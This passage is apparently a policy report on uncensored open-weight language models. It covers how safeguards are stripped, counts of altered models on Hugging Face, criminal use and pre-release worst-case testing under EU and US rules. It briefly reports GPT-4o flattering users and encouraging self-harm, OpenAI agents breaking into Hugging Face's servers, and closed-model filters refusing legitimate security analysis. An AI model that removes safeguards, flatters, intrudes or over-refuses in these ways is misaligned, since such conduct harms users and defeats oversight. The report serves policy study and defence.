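# Can regulation, disclosure and tracing slow the spread of open-weight language models without safeguards?

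## What open-weight models without safeguards are and what slowing their spread would mean

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. The major families usually come with safeguards, chiefly training that makes the model refuse requests for harmful help. Altering the weights can remove that refusal. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI did this with all 21 leading open-weight models it tested, according to the university's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. People who alter models often share them, others compress and copy them, and someone with no technical skill can then run one on a laptop.

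### Open and closed release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next three, the company keeps the weights but lets people use the model through an app, query it from other software through an interface (an API), or also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples. Open-weight release starts at the fifth level, where people can download the weights. At the last two, the developer also publishes training data and code, with or without limits on use. Most downloadable models come without training code or data, and Llama's licence also restricts what users may do, yet people often call all downloadable models "open source".

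Measures that prevent the release of weights also prevent the benefits of publishing them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists benefits that include competition, innovation, outside scrutiny and research that a closed interface does not permit. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to a supplier. In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had prompted talk of restrictions in Washington, dozens of technology companies signed a letter opposing them (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). Anthropic, whose own models are closed, did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a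 public good". He wants mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models, and rejects the letter's claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. The disagreement is mostly about models capable enough to do serious damage.

### What publication does to safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and further training steers it towards answers that rate well, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*. Developers also write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, then train the model to refuse them. Companies with closed models also filter prompts and answers, check account holders and monitor for abuse.

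Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without external filters, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes as trivial for users to disable. The remaining safeguards are trained into the weights, which people can modify. Modified models comply with unsafe requests far more often, though they still refuse some, and unmodified models also comply with some. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports a test of 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

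The developer of a closed model can correct it, restrict it or withdraw it, and can see what people do with it, as Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*. None of this carries over to a published model:

- **Recall.** In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop offering it, but could not reach the copies that people already hold.
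- **Update.** A developer can publish a corrected version. Nobody has to install it, and a user who likes the flaw has every reason not to.
- **Monitoring.** Kapoor and colleagues distinguish use on a person's own machine, on a general cloud service and on a dedicated model-hosting service. The developer sees none of it by default. A dedicated host does know which models it runs, so some monitoring is possible there if the host cooperates. On a private machine there is no such third party.

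Publication also cannot be undone, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem.

### Uncensored models, misuse-oriented models and paid services

Discussions of "malicious AI" tend to conflate uncensored models, misuse-oriented models and paid services. An uncensored model is a general-purpose model that someone has deliberately altered to stop it refusing requests. The Dolphin family is a well-known example, and people use it for ordinary chat as well as for hacking tools. A misuse-oriented model is one built, tuned or sold for a harmful purpose such as fraud or malware. A paid service sells access to either kind of model, so the customer never handles the weights. Venice.ai, for instance, charges per unit of text for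 uncensored models, which it offers alongside mainstream closed models.

Product names are a poor guide to which of these a product is. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the model hub Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub from January 2024 to March 2026, describes two hacking tools by a single GitHub user, one billed as a malware generator. Both ran on a Dolphin model, and their malicious features came from the prompts, connected tools and interface, with no further change to the weights. A ban on models made for crime would not cover the model such a tool runs on, and a count of criminal brand names would overstate how many distinct models exist.

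Researchers also define "uncensored" differently. 10a Labs counts models that someone altered on purpose, while *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had them. Its most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, came from its original developer without moderation mechanisms, so rules aimed at people who strip safeguards would not cover a model like it.

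### From the original developer to the user

One of the models in the 10a Labs survey passed through the whole chain. The original developer, the French company Mistral AI, trained Mistral-Small-24B and published the weights. Venice.ai then commissioned a modifier, the creator of the Dolphin family, to produce an uncensored version. Repackagers published 73 versions of this model on Hugging Face. They mainly quantize models, which means storing each weight at lower numerical precision so that the file is smaller and runs on consumer hardware. On GitHub, 77 applications use either this model or Venice's API, including chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a commercial tool for criminals. The user at the end of the chain may not know which model produces the replies in the chat window.

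Each step takes less skill than the one before. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and observe that the more capable groups can do the difficult work once and publish the result for everyone else. Whether anyone shares an altered model therefore matters more than how many people can alter one. Altering a model has also become much easier in recent months, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The largest models are a partial exception, because just running them takes expensive hardware.

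Deleting the modifier's page for an uncensored model also leaves copies in place. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged versions of each uncensored original, mostly under other people's accounts and in several file formats. Which copies people use seems to depend on convenience. Ollama, a hub where programmers can download a ready-to-run model with one command, appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications surveyed, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%.

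Measures against the spread fall into three groups. Preventive regulation requires or forbids certain actions. For example, it may require tests before release or the removal of certain models from a hub. Disclosure duties require someone to publish or report information. Tracing identifies where a model or its output came from, using a fingerprint (a measurable trait that was already present) or a watermark (a signal added deliberately).

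| Point in the chain | Preventive regulation | Disclosure | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Tests, staged release, durable safeguards | Test results and known risks | Watermark placed before release |
| Modifier | Licence terms, criminal law | Base model and changes made | Fingerprint match to the base model |
| Repackager and model hub | Duties to refuse or remove uploads | Lineage shown on the model's page | Checks of uploads against known models |
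| Application or paid service | Customer checks, limits on what it may offer | Name of the model in use | Identification of the model behind the service |
| User | Penalties for harmful use | Little direct role | Watermark in the output |

Disclosure and tracing can slow the spread of models without safeguards only if someone acts on the information. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes advice from Microsoft and NVIDIA that companies check a cryptographic signature, which shows whether a downloaded file matches the one originally published. This protects companies that want the intact model, but someone looking for an uncensored one has no reason to run the check.

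### Three senses of slowing

"Slowing the spread" can refer to date, capability or reach.

*Date* means that an uncensored version of a given model appears later than it otherwise would. The Chinese developer Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 in stages: vetted security partners evaluated it first, wider access and an API came next, and the weights followed once the safety evaluations were complete. Until that last step, outsiders had no weights to alter. (The account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI.)

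A slowdown in *capability* means the best uncensored model available on a given day is weaker than it would otherwise have been, in general or in one field such as biology. Developers aim for this when they keep hazardous material out of the training data.

*Reach* means that fewer people obtain or use such a model.

Delaying a model's release is easily confused with reducing the capability available at a given time. A six-month delay by every developer would do both, since the best uncensored model on any given day would be weaker. But if only one developer waits while a competitor publishes an equally good model, the best available capability doesn't change.

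If a hub deletes a popular uncensored model, fewer people will obtain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Deletion doesn't change when the model became available or what it can do, and a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or rehosted. Deletion therefore helps more against fraud and harassment, which grow with the number of people who have the model, than against a biological attack, which takes only one competent group. Such a group is the least likely to give up when a download page disappears.

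### Marginal risk and the right comparison

A model that gives harmful help may add little danger if people can find the same help with a web search. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as how much these models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models and older technology. Researchers estimate it with "uplift studies", which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Models have improved greatly since, so findings of low risk from that period are weak evidence about today's models. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still lacked a systematic comparison with existing tools.

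The answer also depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that moves up with each release can hide a steady rise in risk. If ten successive releases each add 5% to the risk left by the one before, each passes a test set at 5%, but the total rises by 63%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers of open-weight models should not justify a release by comparing it with their previous open release, because they cannot withdraw either one. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low even while models improve, so an old baseline may overstate the danger as well as understate it.

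Judging a measure also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A before-and-after comparison can mislead badly when the numbers are rising anyway. 10a Labs found that developers were creating about 30 GitHub applications a month with uncensored models in mid-2024, and at least 140 a month by late 2025. If a rule in force from the start had held the later figure to 100, applications would still have more than tripled, and the rule would look like a failure even though it was preventing at least 40 a month by then.

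A measure can also appear to work when it has barely slowed the spread. A developer may comply fully with a release restriction, but the restriction achieves almost nothing if the people it was meant to stop switch to a comparable model from someone else. Uploads to Hugging Face may also drop because modifiers have moved to a hub that nobody is counting. The 10a Labs survey does not cover ModelScope (a Chinese hub), private repositories or direct downloads, so its figures would show such a move as a decline.

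## How many such models exist and how fast they appear

10a Labs counted 3,471 uncensored models on Hugging Face in early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Other published counts range from about 5,000 to more than 29,000, mostly because they use different definitions and dates. Anyone judging whether a measure slows the spread therefore has to choose one counting method beforehand and keep using it.

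### Why the counts differ

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific modifiers. It found 17,727 repositories, the pages where people publish model files. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them into originals, compressed copies, merges of several models, harmful datasets and false hits (30% of the total). Nobody checked a sample of these decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The survey also counts repositories, so if a modifier uploads the same weights to two of them, both are counted.

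*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also searched by keyword and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 2025, counting both originals and copies. One search term was "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models that people tuned for fiction without trying to remove refusals.

Keyword searches miss uncensored models whose pages don't label them as such, so Lin and colleagues also looked at each model's parent model and training data, which its page often names. If the parent is uncensored and the training data contain harmful answers, the new model is probably uncensored too, however it is described. Using these links and the models' descriptions, the team's classifier labelled 11,598 of 17,104 models uncensored as of July 2025. On models whose status the team already knew, the classifier was right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching.

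About three-quarters of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues counted are compressed copies. Without them, roughly 2,950 remain, not far from the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted eight months later. The totals are similar partly by chance, because Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards, while 10a Labs puts merged models in a separate category.

NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, counts only "abliterated" models, which people make by editing a model's weights directly instead of retraining it. It put the number at more than 5,000 in September 2026, up from none in 2023. WYSU had reported over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Neither explains how it reached its figure, so the lower figure in September doesn't show that the number of models fell.

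The newest and largest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit. In late September 2026 it found more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

| Source of the count | Date | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, found through lineage, with copies | 11,598 |
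| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Keyword matches, with copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Deliberately altered models, copies counted separately | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models only | Over 6,000 |
| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models only | More than 5,000 |
| CBS News | September 2026 | All repositories advertised as uncensored | Over 29,000 |

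It is fairer to compare the 29,000 with the 17,727 repositories that 10a Labs had before it removed false hits and separated out the copies than with the 3,471 that remained afterwards. The rise over half a year is then about 60% rather than eightfold, and even 60% is uncertain because the two organisations may have searched for different terms.

### The pace before and after an automated tool

Modifiers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months to the end of October 2025, and about 338 a month in the following four and a half months. 10a Labs attributes the jump mainly to Heretic, a free program released in late 2025 that automates the modification. Before then, modifiers needed a working knowledge of how language models are built. Heretic produced none of the surveyed models from October 2025 but 132 of those from November, more than half of that month's originals.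 The number of modifiers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

Heretic doesn't account for the whole increase. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the full four and a half months, people using other methods still published about 155 models a month, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those models may be unlabelled Heretic output, since a fifth of all originals give no sign of the method used. The earlier average also covers nearly two years, so the rate just before Heretic appeared may have been higher. A regulator who used 89 a month as the baseline would therefore probably overstate both Heretic's effect and the effect of suppressing it.

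Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said that by May 2026 people had used the program to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total (The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The 10a Labs data imply a much smaller number, roughly 800 originals by early March. Two more months of growth would explain part of the gap, and copies may explain more of it. Weidmann also has an interest in showing that the tool is popular.

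The pace of uploads also depends on the supply of new base models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that uploads jumped after major open-weight releases and grew more slowly in mid-2025, when fewer notable models came out. A measure that took effect during such a lull could get credit for a slowdown it did not cause. Chinese developers supplied the base models for 38% of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey, so the pace does not depend on releases in one country alone.

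A model can lose its safeguards very soon after release. The Financial Times, working with the AI security company Alice, removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times. Weidmann claims to have done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. For models of this size, a hub or regulator that reacts after publication therefore has almost no chance of acting before the first uncensored version exists, though it can still affect how widely that version spreads.

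### Many modifiers, few repackagers

In the 10a Labs survey, 61% of modifiers published only one uncensored model. The 22 most productive accounts made 31% of the originals. Repackaging is far more concentrated: at least 1,011 accounts do it, but three of them made 52% of the compressed copies, and one, mradermacher, made 36% on its own. Mradermacher takes public requests, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. The owner of another of the three accounts says he is part of the mradermacher team, so the three may be only two independent operations. The remaining account has since disappeared from Hugging Face.

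10a Labs concludes that action against a few repackagers would affect more of the supply than action against the same number of modifiers. This fits the figures on who makes the copies today, but those figures do not show how hard the big repackagers would be to replace. These accounts lead because they have automated a routine conversion and built up a following, and a thousand others already do the same work on a smaller scale.

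It is also unclear how much people rely on the compressed copies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that they made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of recorded downloads. The 10.1% probably understates how much people use repackagers' work. The paper attributes 21.5% of downloads to mradermacher alone, and that account mainly publishes compressed copies. The paper inferred compression from labels on the pages, and many pages have none. Neither download figure includes Ollama, where many application developers get their models.

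### What a regulator should count

The total number of repositories is the easiest figure to quote but one of the least useful. It rises when someone converts an old model into another file format, which gives nobody a new capability, and it can hide real change. Lin and colleagues recorded 872 new uploads in March 2025, including copies, and 10a Labs recorded between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. Their definitions differ, but these figures suggest that total uploads had barely grown while the output of original models had nearly quadrupled.

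The best figure to track depends on what a measure is meant to slow. If it is meant to delay uncensored versions, the relevant figure is the time between the publication of a model's weights and the first working uncensored version, recorded for each major release. If it is meant to limit capability, the relevant figure is the best available uncensored model's score on ordinary tests of skill, which could stay the same even if thousands of small altered models disappeared. If it is meant to limit reach, downloads are the natural starting point, with each original and its copies grouped as one model.

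Grouping related models requires knowing which model each one was derived from, and many model pages omit this. The count also has to cover more than one hub, since Lin and colleagues found that a third of their uncensored models also appeared on at least one of five other hubs.

Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download each one. A rented server that starts afresh each day may download the same file every time, while one download by the operator of a chat service can serve thousands of customers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded 43.1 million downloads across its collection, with figures missing for about a tenth of the repositories. At the time, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Uncensored models therefore made up a small part of Hugging Face's traffic, though 43 million is still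 a lot.

This total depends heavily on the definition of "uncensored." Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in all, four times as many. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are original releases from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI, with about 73 million downloads between them. A ban on removing safeguards would not reduce those downloads.

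### From available models to actual use

An application built on an uncensored model is better evidence of use than a download, because someone had to write it. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub. General chatbots make up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs account for 16% each. Most of the applications have a tiny audience. Together they have about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects to bookmark or endorse them. That is an average of seven per application.

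10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, 25%, as explicitly malicious. The category covers hacking, fraud and malware and, more broadly, content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". 10a Labs classed the other 75% as "ambiguous" and had no category for harmless applications. Lin and colleagues had security professionals read 229 GitHub applications and judged 14 of them, about 6%, malicious and most of the rest benign. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how many applications cause harm, because the two studies define "malicious" so differently.

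Some people have non-criminal reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse requests. The YouTuber PewDiePie released Ajax, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with its refusals removed, as a private assistant for e-mail, calendars and web searches (Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*). Security staff have more pressing reasons. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its analysis as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

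More models have not automatically meant more applications. The number of new applications began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before Heretic existed. 10a Labs links this to Ollama, which by then had made uncensored models very easy to install. Dolphin models, which Ollama offers, power 30% of all the applications. The timing is only a correlation, but it suggests that developers already had enough models and were waiting for a convenient way to use them. A measure that halved the output of new uncensored models might make no visible difference to what people build.

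### Criminal and extremist use

The best evidence of criminal use comes from Lin and colleagues. They examined websites that offered uncensored AI services and identified the underlying models by reading settings pages, following user discussions and monitoring network traffic. Uncensored models powered 52 of the services. Sexual role-play was the most common offering, available on 37 services, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 a month. Press reports had linked some of its role-play prompts to child sexual abuse. Muah.AI had renamed its two Dolphin models, so customers could not tell what they were using.

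The same team searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. About 60% advertised applications, including WormGPT, whose seller said it ran on GPT-J-6B. EleutherAI had published that model without safeguards, so the seller didn't need a modifier. In the other listings, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for such products. Criminals clearly know about these models and trade advice on them. But 32 listings is a small number for three large forums, and a listing is not proof that anyone completed a fraud or built working malware.

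There is less evidence about extremists. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower, WYSU reported. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted to make scam calls. Both are online remarks, and nobody has established what followed.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) cites more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, though those deaths might have happened without AI. The organisation does not break the cases down by type of model. In October 2026 it reported no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models in its tests, apart from one extremist chatbot. That statement presumably concerns models without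 safeguards, since the 30 cases would otherwise contradict it.

In two of the better-documented cases, the tool was ChatGPT, a closed model with safeguards. French investigators allege that a man used it to research explosives for an attack in Paris, which he denies having planned (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*). In Israel, prosecutors charged a 16-year-old with attempting an attack on police officers after consulting ChatGPT, according to the same database. ChatGPT has far more users than any uncensored model, and a company that runs a chat service can keep records that investigators later obtain, so these cases don't show that attackers prefer closed models.

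### From use to added harm

Tests of uncensored models mostly measure how often they comply with unsafe requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports compliance rates of 80.0% for altered models and 19.2% for unaltered ones, but it used 50 prompts and only five unaltered models. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the altered models, from an earlier version of the paper.) Some of the prompts request content that is unsafe only under Chinese rules, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence, and ordinary models often comply with those. One poorly safeguarded DeepSeek model also raised the average for unaltered models. Alteration had a clearer effect on requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, where compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

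Alice, a company that sells AI security services, found even higher compliance rates. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that Alice altered six models with Heretic and tried 110 prompts on subjects that included chemical weapons, malware and violent extremism. The altered models complied with 96 to 100% of the prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron complied with all of them after refusing every one before it was altered, so strong refusal training had given it no protection. Alice has a commercial interest in the problem, but Tech Against Terrorism found much the same. In its July 2026 test, two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. In October, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 to about 3 on the organisation's 100-point safety scale after it was altered.

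A model may comply with a request and still give no useful help, because its answer is wrong or a web search would give the same information. The October benchmark scores only whether a model supplies what the user requested, not whether anyone could carry it out, as CBS News notes. In July, Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for information available elsewhere, and judged that about a third of nearly 2,500 responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. That judgement was based on the text of the responses, and nobody tested whether people with the answers could do more than people without them.

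Models that still have their safeguards also answer many dangerous requests, which complicates the case against uncensored models. They made up 25 of the 27 models in the July test. Across all 27, models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the same request came with a research purpose attached. If an ordinary model already answers a question, or answers it once the user claims to be a researcher, an uncensored version adds little risk. The added risk is greatest where ordinary models refuse reliably and the answer is both accurate and hard to find elsewhere.

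In a Hudson Institute paper on the Islamic State's adoption of AI, Broekaret and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst terrorism scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens likelier ones, such as propaganda and operational planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can accumulate. Regulators therefore have reason to consider how many people a model reaches, even if its effect per user is modest, and to give the few most capable models separate attention.

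### What local use hides

When models run on private computers, outsiders cannot see how many people use them, what those people ask, how often the answers help or whether anyone acts on them. NCITE describes conversations with these models as untraceable by anyone, including the police. The conversations cannot be monitored remotely, but a seized computer may still hold the model and saved chats.

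Misuse is much easier to observe on hosted tools than on private machines. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned their accounts. It could do so partly because Claude runs on systems the company oversees. Researchers can sometimes observe hosted tools too. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined popular image tools hosted on Hugging Face, along with some that its investigators created. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and most of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. These figures cover image generators and cannot be applied to language models. No comparable sample exists for language models on private machines.

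The lack of confirmed attacks with uncensored models is therefore weak evidence that they are harmless, but it is not evidence of a large hidden problem either. The number of available models does not show how often they are misused. Court records and seized devices are the most direct sources, but they cover only people who were caught, often long after the event. They can also be misleading about whether a restriction works. If a restriction pushed would-be offenders from local models to hosted services, where companies can detect them, recorded cases could rise while actual misuse fell.

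## Testing models before their weights are published

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a tester assesses how much harm the model could do after other people have altered it. The developer publishes the weights only if the result is acceptable. Otherwise, it can delay publication or keep the weights private for good, which measures taken after publication cannot achieve.

### The steps of a release test

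Laws and bills mostly decide which models need testing by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in basic arithmetic operations. Developers know this number in advance, and a high cut-off spares universities and small companies the expense of testing. But computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Amodei points out that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, takes much less computation than training from scratch. A distilled model could therefore be dangerous and still fall below the cut-off.

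A company with a closed model can reasonably test it with the safeguards in place, because the company controls them. A regulator learns little from testing an open-weight model this way, since users can change the model after they download it. In worst-case testing, the tester alters the model as a capable adversary would, then measures what it can do. The result depends on how much skill and money the tester assumes the adversary has, and on which tools the model is allowed to use.

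Interpreting the scores then requires a danger threshold, which can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold describes a level of harm. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. A relative threshold limits the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing the results, because a company with a finished model and a bad score has a strong incentive to decide that the threshold was too strict.

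If the altered model stays below the threshold, the developer publishes the weights. Otherwise, the developer can sell access through an API, retrain the model or wait. Waiting helps only if the danger shrinks in the meantime, for example because software companies use a stronger closed model to find and fix the flaws that the open one could exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the capability lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months by mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

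### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI followed these steps with gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The team trained copies of the model to stop refusing requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

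The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the original scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered version scored higher than human experts, who got roughly 20%. Testing only the original would have missed this capability.

Its other results were weaker. Experts were still better at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The team also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High level. Altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with a web browser. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Neither version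 could complete a simulated network attack without hints, mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add only slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models, and these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The comparison probably overstates the addition, because OpenAI did not give the competing models the same training. But OpenAI may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do on its own, because the training sets were small and the tools simple. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that an adversary might gain more by restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

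OpenAI also chose which adversary to simulate, set the threshold and decided whether to release the model. SecureBio provided a partial outside check on the biology scores, but no US law at the time gave anyone outside the company a formal role in the release decision. The study shows that a well-resourced developer can carry out a worst-case test, but because the model passed, it can't show that such testing slows the spread of models without safeguards.

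### The UK and US assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Two outside evaluators, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a week to test the model. They published a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the deadline for the weights.

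*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks in June. One test used 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

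The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. A real company would be harder to attack, since the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

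Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and the release went ahead with no visible change. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*, reported that the weights were live by the end of July. Neither institute had any legal power to stop their publication.

This was also a less demanding test than OpenAI's. The institutes used the version Moonshot hosted, which limited them to a selection of their usual tests. They did not have the weights, so they could not train the model to be a better attacker. Their work shows that outsiders can test a model before its weights are public, even without authority over the developer, as long as the developer offers a hosted version first.

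### What Europe requires and how American policy began

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless their model carries systemic risk.

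These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not make developers wait for official approval, so a company can publish first and face the Commission later. By then, recalling an open-weight model would close the official download page but leave every existing copy in use. The threat of a fine may still make developers more careful before release. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also calls for safeguards that resist removal by fine-tuning, which is difficult to demonstrate without testing an altered model. Four months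 of enforcement is too short to show whether the Act or the code has delayed a release.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks by collecting evidence and comparing it with set indicators, and be ready to act if the danger grew. The Kimi K3 assessment is the kind of monitoring the NTIA recommended, but there is still no rule for which test results should lead to which actions.

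In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit advanced models for government review 30 days before release. An earlier draft had called for 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The White House kept the resulting framework private. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that this leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. In August officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open models (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

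### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would have to set risk thresholds, assess their models against them and pay for a yearly audit. Those that spend at least $10 billion and have more than $5 billion in revenue would also need continuous assessment by a government-licensed evaluator.

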